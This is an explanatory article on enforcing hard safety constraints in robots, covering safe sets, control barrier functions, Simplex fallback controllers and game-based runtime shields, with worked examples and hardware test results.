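# Hard safety constraints in robots: what the theory guarantees and what deployed machines do

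## What a hard safety constraint is and what a guarantee of one says

A hard safety constraint is a condition that a robot must never violate, however much time or energy a violation would save. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of ways to enforce such constraints, gives three examples: an automated car must never drive off the highway, a robotic prosthesis must never force a joint past its wearer's range of motion, and a drone must never fall out of the sky. In a factory, the usual constraint is that the machine must not strike or crush a worker, and traditionally a fence enforces it. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, classes fenced and similarly guarded robots as "non-collaborative" and distinguishes them from collaborative applications, which engineers design for direct interaction with workers. Without a fence, the robot's own control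 system has to enforce the constraint.

### An arm and a worker at one bench

Take a small robot arm that passes screws across a workbench to a worker. To keep the mathematics short, suppose that only one line matters, the line between the arm's gripper and the worker's nearer hand. The *state* is whatever describes the situation at an instant. Here two numbers suffice, the gap d and the speed v at which the gripper is closing it:

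x = (d, v)

A real arm with six joints needs twelve numbers for itself alone, an angle and a speed for each joint. The *input* is what the controller commands. Here it is an acceleration u, and the motors and brakes limit it to some maximum a:

−a ≤ u ≤ a

The hard constraint is that the gap never closes:

d(t) > 0 for all t ≥ 0

The program that makes the robot pick up the screws and hand them over is called the *nominal controller*. It may be hand-written code or a neural network. Engineers who use the methods described below do not rely on it for safety.

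### Constraint and penalty

Engineers often make a controller safer by penalizing harmful actions during training. Suppose an engineer trains the arm to minimize a total penalty, with one point for each second of working time and 100 points for each blow to the hand. A controller that minimizes this total will hit the hand whenever doing so saves more than 100 seconds. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points per blow makes blows rarer, but the controller will still hit the hand if that saves more than 10,000 seconds.

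Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against using such penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They write about deep learning, but their simplest example needs only calculus. Choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, which lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, exactly at the limit. Now replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c·sin x, where c is the penalty weight. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x equals 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit with more margin than required. No value of c gives arcsin ε, because the curve is hump-shaped and its lowest points are at its ends. Convex problems, which have no such humps, do have a correct weight, but one has to know it in advance. Robot motion problems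 are seldom convex, since even the choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right makes a problem non-convex.

They also object that penalties weaken accountability, because someone can lower a penalty and call it tuning, while raising a stated limit visibly changes the requirement. They concede that a constraint a trained model satisfies on its training data may not hold on new data. This matters a good deal for robots, because stating a requirement as a constraint does not by itself enforce it.

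*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety requirements into three levels. At the strongest level, the robot satisfies the constraint at every step. At the middle level, it does so with at least some probability p. At the weakest, a penalty only encourages it to do so. The middle level can sound stricter than it is. If the arm hands over a screw every ten seconds and p is 99.9% per hand-over, the requirement permits an average of nearly three blows per eight-hour shift. Hsu and colleagues accept probabilistic limits for a robot vacuum cleaner but distrust them for cars, where a system can fail every time in some rare situation and still look safe on average.

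*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and lists what they require: accurate models, a calculation that always has a solution, and tolerance for cautious behaviour. The review also describes a hybrid, in which the controller enforces the constraint when some allowed command satisfies it and falls back on a penalty when none does. An engineer may well call that design a hard constraint, but it is one only while an allowed command can satisfy it.

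### No collision now, no collision ever

A robot can satisfy the constraint at one instant and already be moving too fast to avoid violating it. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) takes from the manufacturer's documents a speed of 0.5 m/s and a stopping time of 0.4 seconds for the UR3, a small arm made by Universal Robots. If the arm brakes evenly, it decelerates at 1.25 m/s² and stops in 10 cm. When the gripper is moving at that speed towards a worker's hand one centimetre away, the constraint still holds because it is touching nobody. But even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the hand at about 0.47 m/s. To stop within the centimetre, it would have to be moving no faster than about 0.16 m/s when it starts braking.

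Such a position is an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept, defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot then follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that for a body with limited braking the set of these states grows with the square of the speed, since the stopping distance is v²/2a. At 1 m/s the bench arm would need 40 cm to stop.

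What a designer wants, then, is a smaller set than "all states without a collision". A *safe set* is a set of states that satisfy the constraint and inside which some allowed input can always keep the robot. For the arm, with the worker's hand at rest, it is

S = {(d, v) : d > 0 and, if v > 0, d > v²/2a}

A controller makes this set *forward invariant* if a robot that starts inside never leaves:

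if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0

A system can be at rest and satisfy its constraint but still be outside the set. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the example of an upright pendulum that must stay within 0.3 radians of vertical. The pendulum is one metre long and weighs two kilograms, and its motor can supply 3 newton-metres of torque. At 0.2 radians, gravity exerts a torque of about 4 newton-metres. A pendulum at rest there satisfies the constraint but will break it, because the motor is too weak to stop it falling.

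Safety is harder to guarantee around moving people. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) derives the gap a robot needs when an object approaches it at speed w and never stops. The gap is (v + w)²/2a, and by the end of it the robot must be retreating at speed w. For the bench arm and a hand approaching at 2 m/s, that is 2.5 metres. An arm fixed to a bench soon runs out of room to retreat, so if the worker may keep reaching for it, no state guarantees "no contact ever". Industrial practice therefore changes the constraint. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 permits two forms that an arm can meet. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must stop before a person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, contact may happen, but its force must stay below a limit for the part of the body concerned. Both amount to a cap on the arm's speed (*Reactive and Safety-Aware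 Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, 2025).

Fraichard derives three rules for robot planning: a robot must consider its own dynamics, consider how the things around it will move, and look ahead without a time limit. He then checks the collision-avoidance methods of museum tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had run in crowds without noticeable trouble. Each method breaks at least one rule, and two treat a walking visitor as a stationary object. He conjectures that the machines ran without noticeable trouble because visitors avoided them.

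### What a guarantee covers

To keep the arm inside S, an engineer can place a *safety filter* between the nominal controller and the motors. If a command keeps the state inside the safe set, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter alters the command as little as possible or substitutes a braking manoeuvre. Because the filter handles safety separately from the task, the same filter can be used for any task. Hsu and colleagues prove that an ideal filter exists, one that interferes only when the next step would leave the largest possible safe set. They add that nobody can compute it for most useful robots. The standard numerical method becomes impractical at about six state variables, and a six-joint arm needs twelve. Filters used in practice therefore rely on smaller safe sets, which restrict the robot more than necessary. In the extreme case, the set contains only motionless,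 collision-free positions, so an arm confined to it is safe but cannot move to deliver a screw.

Every guarantee about such a filter has the same logical form:

if the conditions hold and x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0

According to Hsu and colleagues, a guarantee establishes only the conditions under which a system will avoid one specified class of failure, so the objection critics sometimes raise, that it promises absolute safety, is a misreading. A proof about the distance between a gripper and a person's hand doesn't cover a part that flies out of a broken gripper or a whipping air hose, both of which OSHA lists among the hazards of robot work. If one of the conditions fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the machine.

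The conditions are easiest to see in the sum that ISO/TS 15066 uses for the smallest permissible distance between person and robot, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) breaks into its parts:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

1. The robot can brake hard enough. S_s is the distance the arm covers while stopping, and it has to hold for every posture and load. For a walking robot this is already in doubt: *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, and so offers a bound from the worst stop measured and declines to call it certified.
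2. The computer acts in time. S_r is the distance the arm covers before it starts to brake. Many proofs also assume a controller that acts continuously, while a real one acts in steps, and the constraint has to hold between the steps too.
3. The model and the sensors are right. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and C for how far a hand can intrude before a sensor registers it. The basic theory often needs no such allowances because it assumes the problem away: Wabersich and colleagues begin with a known model and direct, continuous measurement of the state.
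4. People move within assumed limits. S_h is the distance a person covers while the robot reacts and stops. The standard ISO 13855 fixes the speeds at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. In the UR3 example the total comes to about 0.8 metres, and the person's walking during the 0.4-second stop accounts for 0.64 of it. Assume a reaching hand instead, and the hand alone uses up the whole 0.8.
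5. The safety layer is running, and every command to the motors passes through it. The sum has no term for this one. A filter that someone has switched off, or that a second command path bypasses, leaves all the distances as they were and protects nobody.

### Where enforcement can sit

Robots rarely have a single controller. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a three-layer pattern that recurs across engineered systems. The top layer decides what to do and runs slowest. The middle layer plans a trajectory, and a fast feedback layer at the bottom makes the machine follow it. On the bench, these layers would choose the next screw, plan the gripper's path, and run the servo loop that drives each joint.

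A designer can build the constraint into the planner, which can look ahead and route the gripper around the worker but depends on the layers below to follow the plan. A safety filter usually sits lower, between the nominal controller and the servo loop. The servo loop can also cap speeds and torques. It reacts fastest, but if it receives only joint angles, it has no information about where the worker's hand is.

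Machine builders also add protective functions that work independently of the task program, often on a separate safety controller with its own hardware. Universal Robots' manual page *Configurable Safety Functions* lists limits on speed, force, stopping time and stopping distance, along with planes that the tool may not cross. The arm slows before it reaches a plane, because the function allows for the distance it needs to stop. This commercial product thus distinguishes a constraint (not crossing the plane) from a safe set (the states from which the arm can still stop in time). The planes are fixed, however, so they do not follow a worker's moving hand.

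The last safeguard is a fence, which is outside the robot. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three setups for fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage: a robot behind a fence, a robot beside workers under fixed sensors, and an autonomous robot whose safety zone moves with it. A fence works without a model of the arm or an estimate of where the worker's hand is, but it protects workers only while they stay on the other side. OSHA points out that a technician who is teaching a robot its task may be standing within its reach.

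### Four views of how to keep a robot safe

Specialists disagree about which of these measures deserves trust. Control theorists want a proof from the robot's equations of motion, now most often using a control barrier function. This is a function of the robot's state, and some allowed input can always keep its value from falling too fast as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, would leave the nominal controller unproven and surround it with a runtime shield, which uses a model of possible moves to find and block actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation. Standards and machine-safety engineers rely on a few simple protective functions, designed to fail rarely and into a safe condition, and grade each one by how rarely it fails dangerously. Others judge a robot's safety by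 its count of injuries and near misses over many hours of real work, whatever anyone has proved about its software.

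## The case for control barrier functions

A safety filter must check many times a second whether the next command could lead to a state from which the robot cannot avoid hitting someone. Searching every possible future motion would take far too long, so control theorists use a control barrier function (CBF), which reduces this check to a single inequality involving the robot's current state and command. The proof of safety doesn't assume anything about the nominal controller, so it holds even if that controller is a neural network that nobody can analyse.

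### From Nagumo's theorem to the modern definition

Take a function h of the state that is positive inside a set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the condition under which a system that starts in such a set never leaves it. At no point on the edge may h be falling:

h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

Here h' is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea's later history. Mathematicians rediscovered it more than once, and in the 2000s it reappeared as *barrier certificates*, which researchers used to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative wherever the system may start, positive wherever it would be unsafe, and never rising as the system runs. Because the function starts at or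 below zero and never rises, the system cannot reach an unsafe state, and researchers can prove this without computing any trajectories.

Both results describe systems with no control input, whereas a robot's controller can choose among commands. An early definition of a control barrier function required that, at every point in the set, some command keep h from decreasing. This is much stricter than necessary. If h is the distance between a gripper and a worker, an arm following this rule could never move the gripper closer to the worker, even from the far end of the bench.

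In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) relaxed the rule by letting h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. A 2014 conference version had used a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the set, hence the word "barrier". The later form, which is zero at the edge, has largely replaced it because it is still defined if the robot strays outside the set.

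### The condition and the theorem

The theory covers robots whose equation of motion has the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

The term f(x) is how the state changes when the input u is zero. For an arm, it includes joints that are already turning and the pull of gravity. The term g(x) is how strongly each input acts on each part of the state. The designer then chooses a smooth function h, and the set to be kept safe is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. By the chain rule,

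h'(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

where ∇h, the gradient, lists how fast h changes with each component of the state. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state in the region of interest some allowed input u achieves

h'(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α may be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The hardware experiments described below all use the simplest choice, which multiplies h by a positive constant, also written α and called the *barrier gain*. At the edge of the set, h is zero and the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Far inside the set, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so almost any command satisfies the condition.

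The words "some allowed input" are an important part of the definition. A distance to an obstacle is easy to write down, but it is only a *candidate barrier* until someone has checked that the robot's real motors and brakes can always satisfy the inequality.

The central theorem, as Ames and co-authors state it in their 2019 survey, has three hypotheses:

1. h is continuously differentiable and is a control barrier function on a region that contains the set.
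2. The gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the edge of the set.
3. The controller satisfies the inequality at every state, and it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes the command by at most a proportionate amount.

A robot that meets these hypotheses and starts in the set stays in it. With a constant gain, the reason takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

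d/dt [h·e^(αt)] = (h' + αh)·e^(αt) ≥ 0

The product h(t)·e^(αt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). The right-hand side shrinks but never becomes negative, so h never does either. The argument assumes Lipschitz continuity because without it the equation of motion may not have a unique solution. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a filter of this kind produces Lipschitz continuous commands.

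The same inequality also helps if sensor noise or a model error lets the state leave the safe set. There, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the controller has to increase h towards zero. The older boundary condition doesn't cover this case.

Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If the set is closed and bounded, the gradient condition holds, and some controller of any design can keep the robot inside, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some function α. Requiring the inequality therefore rules out no set that another method could have kept safe. The converse does not help find such a set, which is a separate and much harder problem.

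### The quadratic program

At each time step the filter solves a small optimization problem:

choose u to minimize ½‖u − k(x)‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

The first line measures the distance between the filtered command u and the nominal command k(x). Squaring the distance penalizes large changes and makes the problem quadratic. The second line is the barrier condition. The robot has already measured its state x, so f, g, h and the gradient are known numbers, and the only unknown is u, which appears linearly. Problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints are among the easiest in optimization, and standard software solves one of this size in a millisecond or two.

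With a single constraint and no limits on the input, the answer is a formula. Write s for the amount by which the nominal command falls short of the constraint. If s is zero or less, u = k(x). Otherwise

u = k(x) + s·(∇h·g)ᵀ / ‖∇h·g‖²

The correction changes the input in the direction that raises h fastest, by just enough to meet the constraint. Engineers can add motor limits and further obstacles as extra constraints in the program, but there may then be no command that satisfies them all.

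The filter finds the nearest safe command only for the current instant. It does not plan ahead, so it may stop an arm in front of an obstacle that a small detour two seconds earlier would have avoided.

Ames and colleagues use the same program to settle conflicts between safety and the task. In their simulated cruise control, the driver has set a speed higher than that of the car in front. The program penalizes departures from the set speed but treats the following distance as a hard constraint, so the car slows down. Ramirez and co-authors' objection to penalties does not apply here, because no weight on the set speed, however large, can make the solver violate the distance constraint.

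### A robot that takes speed commands

Consider a robot that must stay 0.3 m from a person. Let p be the gap between them and let the input u be the speed at which the robot approaches. If the person stands still, then

p' = −u, h = p − 0.3, h' = −u

and the barrier condition −u ≥ −αh becomes a speed limit:

u ≤ αh

At a gap of 0.8 m, h is 0.5 m. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 1.0 m/s. If the nominal controller commands 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces the command to 1.0 m/s. It would not change a command of 0.7 m/s.

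If the nominal controller keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, the filter holds the robot exactly at its limit, so h' = −2h and h(t) = 0.5·e^(−2t).

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Permitted approach speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The distance still to go halves about every 0.35 seconds. It never reaches zero, so the gap never quite shrinks to 0.3 m.

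The same method works when the person is moving. If she walks towards the robot at speed w, the gap closes at u + w, and the robot's speed limit becomes u ≤ 2h − w. When she is 0.8 m away and walking slowly, at 0.4 m/s, the robot may approach at up to 0.6 m/s. If she walks faster than 1.0 m/s at that distance, the limit is negative and the robot has to back away.

The gain α affects how the robot slows down more than where it stops. With α = 0.5, the robot would have slowed to 0.25 m/s by the time the gap was 0.8 m. With α = 10, it could keep its full 1.5 m/s until the gap was 0.45 m, but would then have to slow very sharply. If the gain is high enough, the filter becomes a switch that does nothing until the last moment. Wabersich and colleagues simulate a switching filter on their upright pendulum. It keeps the pendulum safe, but near the edge of the set the motor command jumps rapidly between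 the nominal controller and the safe one, a fault known as chattering. They recommend a CBF to get a smooth command instead.

### When the command sets acceleration

Most motors produce torque, which changes speed only through acceleration. The command u is then an acceleration, and the derivative of the gap is h' = −v, where v is the robot's current speed. Since u does not appear in h', the quadratic program cannot change h' by choosing u. The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears. For a distance constraint, it is one if the robot takes speed commands and two if it takes torque commands.

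The usual remedy is a *high-order* control barrier function, which applies the same trick twice. First define a new function

ψ = h' + α₁h

and then require of the command that

ψ' ≥ −α₂ψ

The second inequality keeps ψ from becoming negative, by the argument above. Since ψ ≥ 0 is the original barrier condition on h, h also stays non-negative. For a constraint of relative degree three, the designer adds another layer.

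In the example, with both gains at 2 per second, ψ = 2h − v, and the requirement works out as

u ≤ 4h − 4v

At a gap of 0.8 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the limit on acceleration is zero, so the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At the same gap and 1.0 m/s, it must brake at 2 m/s² or more. This exceeds the UR3 arm's 1.25 m/s², which is why a candidate barrier needs checking against the robot's actual braking ability. At 1.5 m/s, ψ is negative because the robot is moving too fast, even though it is far enough from the person. The theorem's guarantee does not apply in this case, because it requires both h and ψ to be zero or above at the start.

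In *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation*, Singletary, Guffey and colleagues (2022) keep the simpler filter by computing a safe speed command and leaving the arm's own low-level controller to follow it, an arrangement common in industrial arms. They prove that the arm stays safe if it starts with some margin and the error between commanded and actual speed decays exponentially at a rate λ greater than α. In the one-dimensional example, where α = 2 per second, if the error starts at 0.4 m/s and decays at λ = 10 per second, the margin needed is 0.4/(10 − 2) = 0.05 m, or 5 cm.

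### Tests on hardware

Singletary and colleagues built their filter for Flippy2, a Miso Robotics robot that lifts baskets in and out of deep fryers. Its arm, a FANUC LR Mate, works among 36 modelled objects, often with less than a few centimetres of clearance. Workers nudge the baskets and fryers out of place, so a path that was clear earlier in the day may later be blocked. The team stored paths that had worked before and used the filter to adjust the closest one to the kitchen's current layout. The barrier function h was the distance between the arm and its surroundings.

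The tests covered two movements, fryer to hanger and hanger to fryer, each with the neighbouring basket either submerged or hanging. Each of the four set-ups was run 25 times, and the filter produced a collision-free path in all 100 runs. On average, each call to the filter took 2 milliseconds and each complete movement took 223 milliseconds. The paper gives an average of 5,923 for TrajOpt, a conventional path planner, but doesn't state the unit. If that figure is also in milliseconds, the filter was about 27 times faster.

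This is good evidence of speed and practicality, but weaker evidence of safety around people. The filter worked out each path before the arm moved, on the assumption that nothing except what the arm was carrying would move in the meantime, and a glass pane separated the arm from the workers. A filter that failed in 3% of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a collision, and the paper describes kitchens that need hundreds or thousands of motion plans a day.

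The proof also has a gap, because the theorem needs a smooth h and the distance between two complicated shapes is not smooth where the nearest point jumps from one surface to another. Singletary and co-authors compensate with a margin equal to twice an upper bound on the speed of any point on the arm. Right next to an obstacle, the constraint would then require the arm to retreat faster than it can move, so the guarantee does not hold over the last stretch before contact, where a frying robot does much of its work.

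Kaypak, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Robotic Arm Interaction via 3D Convex Shapes*, tested a harder case with a moving obstacle. They mounted two Franka Research 3 arms within reach of each other and gave them crossing paths. Four imaginary ellipsoids enclosed each arm's last links and gripper, and a high-order barrier kept every ellipsoid of one arm away from every ellipsoid of the other, for a total of 16 pairs. The arms completed all ten pairs of crossing paths without a collision under each version of the filter. In a further demonstration, they passed objects around a shared table. Approximating the slowest part of the calculation raised the filter's average rate from 150 to 400 updates a second.

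Their simulations with four arms are more informative, because some of them failed. One central filter for all the arms succeeded on all 100 sets of paths that would otherwise have led to a collision. When each arm ran its own filter and took half the responsibility for avoiding each neighbour, the success rate fell to 96%, or 98% with a relaxed version of the constraint. In the failed runs, an arm's quadratic program had no solution, so the filter had no permitted command to give. A separate, simpler emergency routine then braked all the arms, and none collided. Each arm could read the others' joint angles and speeds directly, which it could not do with a person.

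*Safety and Efficiency in Robotics* (2022), by Ferraguti, Talignani Landi and co-authors, is a tutorial on CBFs for robots that share work with people. It starts with toy examples with source code, moves on to robot arms, and ends with an experimental validation of CBF control in an industrial set-up for human–robot collaboration. The acknowledgements thank the robot maker FANUC and the head of its research laboratory, so at least one large manufacturer has taken an interest in the method.

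A barrier can also limit how hard a robot hits, which is the aim of power and force limiting. In *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024) set h equal to a maximum kinetic energy minus the arm's current kinetic energy. Motor torque changes energy directly, so the relative degree is one and no second layer is needed. The filter doesn't need a camera either, since the limit applies whether or not anyone is near. They prove that the filter can only take energy out of the arm, whatever the nominal controller does.

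Califano and co-authors ran the filter on a seven-joint Franka arm at 1,000 updates a second. In the first test, the target position jumped back and forth by 40 cm. The arm's energy reached 2.3 joules without the filter but stayed within the 1 joule limit with it. One joule is the energy of a 2 kg mass moving at 1 m/s. In the second test, a string held the arm down against a force of 50 newtons and then suddenly let go, as when a tool slips off a surface. At the highest gain, 50 per second, the arm briefly exceeded its limit, which they attribute to motors that could not follow the torque commands quickly enough. At lower gains, the arm stayed well below the limit.

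The third test involved a person, who pushed the arm by hand while the limit stood at 0.3 joules. The arm exceeded the limit without the filter, and by less with it. Even when the filter received an estimate of the pushing force, the arm went slightly over, because the estimate was poor. The theorem is not at fault here, since the basic model contains no outside forces. For a steady push that supplies power P, Califano and colleagues derive how far the energy settles above the limit:

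excess energy = P/α

A fourth experiment, with gains from 5 to 50, closely matched the formula. A push of 5 watts would leave the arm 0.1 joules over its limit at a gain of 50, and 1 joule over at a gain of 5. So although a low gain kept the arm well below its limit when the string let go, it is the worse choice when someone leans on the arm. An engineer who has to set one gain for both cases must decide which is more likely to hurt someone.

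## The case for runtime shields and fallback controllers

To use a control barrier function, engineers must first find one that the robot's real brakes can satisfy, which is often the hardest part of the work for a machine with many joints. Advocates of runtime shields and fallback controllers start instead with a simple manoeuvre that engineers usually already have and trust, such as braking to a halt. The nominal controller may issue any command that leaves enough time for that manoeuvre afterwards.

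As with a barrier function, engineers don't have to prove anything about the nominal controller or establish its safety by testing alone. They have to verify only the monitor and the fallback controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need some 114,000 years to fly that long, and testing would have to start over after every software change. The paper still calls for some confidence in the nominal controller and treats the monitor as an addition to it.

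### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and co-workers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they originally designed it to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software without stopping it. The architecture combines the nominal controller with a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that switches between them.

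The switching rule depends on the notion of a *recoverable* state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines. From a recoverable state, the fallback controller can keep the machine within its limits, and in recoverable states, for all future time. These states therefore form a safe set, but one that belongs to a particular fallback controller. In each control period:

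1. The nominal controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state to which that command would lead by the end of the period.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the command goes to the motors.
4. If it is not, the fallback controller takes over.

From a recoverable state, the fallback controller always takes the machine to another recoverable state, and the decision module blocks any other command that would lead to an unrecoverable one. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever commands the nominal controller issues.

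The bench arm from the earlier example is closing on a stationary hand at 0.5 m/s, and its decision module runs ten times a second. The gripper moves 5 cm between checks and needs another 10 cm to stop, so the module lets the arm continue while the gap is more than 15 cm and brakes at the first check that finds less.

Most machines have no formula for their recoverable states like the arm's v²/2a. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the decision module simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state. It then checks that every point on the simulated path satisfies the constraint and that the path ends somewhere the machine can remain indefinitely, such as at rest. The designer needs to know in advance only those end states, the fallback controller and an accurate model of the machine. However, this method requires more onboard computation, and small errors in the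 model distort the prediction more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the switching rule as the difficult part, since it has to be safe without triggering the fallback controller needlessly. Engineers have to design a new rule for each machine. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the nominal controller. If the decision module crashes, nothing can activate the fallback controller.

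### Shields computed from a game

Simplex starts from a fallback controller that an engineer has already designed. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and co-authors proposed computing the protective layer automatically from a written requirement, and called this layer a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

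One way to build a shield is to treat safety as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The designer lists a finite number of states and everything that either player could do in each. An algorithm marks the states that break the safety requirement. It then marks every state in which, whatever the robot does, some move by the surroundings leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. From any unmarked state, the robot can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. The shield can give the robot's learning algorithm a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the algorithm chooses it.

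One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The game has 602 states, and solving it shows that the valve must not be opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a rule that nobody wrote into the requirement. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank to its 100-litre limit.

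A shield for a robot approaching a person is small enough to work out by hand. The floor between them is divided into cells, and g is the number of cells in the gap, with contact at g = 0. The robot and the person can each advance at most one cell per step. Braking takes one step, during which the robot still moves. The robot must be at rest before contact.

While the robot is moving, the gap can therefore shrink by two cells in a step, even if the robot is braking. If the gap is 2 or less, a moving robot may make contact before it stops, so those states are lost. At a gap of 3 the robot must brake, which leaves it at rest with at least one cell to spare. Continuing could leave it moving with a gap of 1, which is a lost state. It must also brake at 4, because continuing could lead to a gap of 2. At 5 it can continue, because the worst result is a gap of 3, from which it can still brake in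 time.

| Gap while moving | Worst result of continuing | Worst result of braking | Shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Moving, gap of 3 or more | At rest, gap of 3 or more | Either |
| 4 | Moving, gap of 2 (lost) | At rest, gap of 2 | Braking only |
| 3 | Moving, gap of 1 (lost) | At rest, gap of 1 | Braking only |
| 2 or less | Contact while moving | Contact while moving | Already lost |

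If the person stands still when the gap is 4, the robot brakes even though it could have safely taken another step. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a better algorithm would not remove this caution. Their shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model allows would then break the requirement. To make the robot less cautious, the designer must narrow the range of human behaviour that the model allows.

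That assumption can be wrong. Suppose someone runs at two cells a step. The shield lets the robot continue at a gap of 5, the gap falls to 2, and a collision can follow even if the robot brakes at once. Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the robot, because no shield could guard against everything. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the runner, even if the shield was calculated correctly.

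The designer of a game-based shield therefore needs, in advance, at least a coarse model of every way the surroundings could change. For a robot arm the model has to be very coarse, because dividing each of the twelve numbers that describe a six-joint arm into just ten bands would already give a trillion states.

### Why the robot must be at rest before contact

Fraichard's formula implies that an arm unable to retreat cannot guarantee "no contact, ever", and the grid gives the same result. With the robot at rest and a gap of 1, the person can step forward and touch it, so that state is unsafe. A gap of 2 can become a gap of 1, so it is unsafe too. Each pass of the algorithm marks one more cell as unsafe until no safe state remains, because no robot can stop a person from walking into it.

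The controller can ensure that the robot adds no speed of its own to a collision, so engineers usually require the robot to be at rest before contact. This works only if the robot is harmless when stationary and has a safe way to stop. A hot tool is still dangerous at rest, as is an arm that has stopped with somebody's hand pinned to the bench, and an aircraft in flight has no safe way to stop.

### Checking each motion against a verified stop

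Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich avoids the trillion states by checking only the motion that the robot is about to make. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, apply this to an arm that a neural network controls. At every update their shield does the following:

1. It plans the next short stretch of the motion that the network wants.
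2. It adds a failsafe motion, which brakes the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
3. It computes the person's *reachable set*, which is everywhere that each part of the body could get to in that time. It models the arm and the body as capsules, cylinders with rounded ends.
4. If no capsule of the arm can meet a capsule of the person before the stop is complete, the arm carries out the new stretch. Otherwise it carries out the failsafe motion that passed the previous check.

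*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why this works indefinitely. The arm starts at rest and never begins a new motion unless a verified stop can follow it. If a check fails, the arm can still use the stop verified by the last successful check. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the earlier checks as ruling out contact entirely, but they extend only until the arm has stopped, so their effect is the same "at rest before contact".

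The shield is less restrictive when it updates more often than the network issues actions. With the UR3 figures used above, a shield that updates every 0.1 seconds needs a gap of 1.15 metres, because a reaching hand covers 1 metre and the arm 15 cm during that delay and the 0.4-second stop. Updating every 0.01 seconds reduces the gap to about 0.93 metres. Slowing the arm helps far more. At 0.05 m/s it stops in 0.04 seconds, so a gap of about 10 cm is enough with the faster updates.

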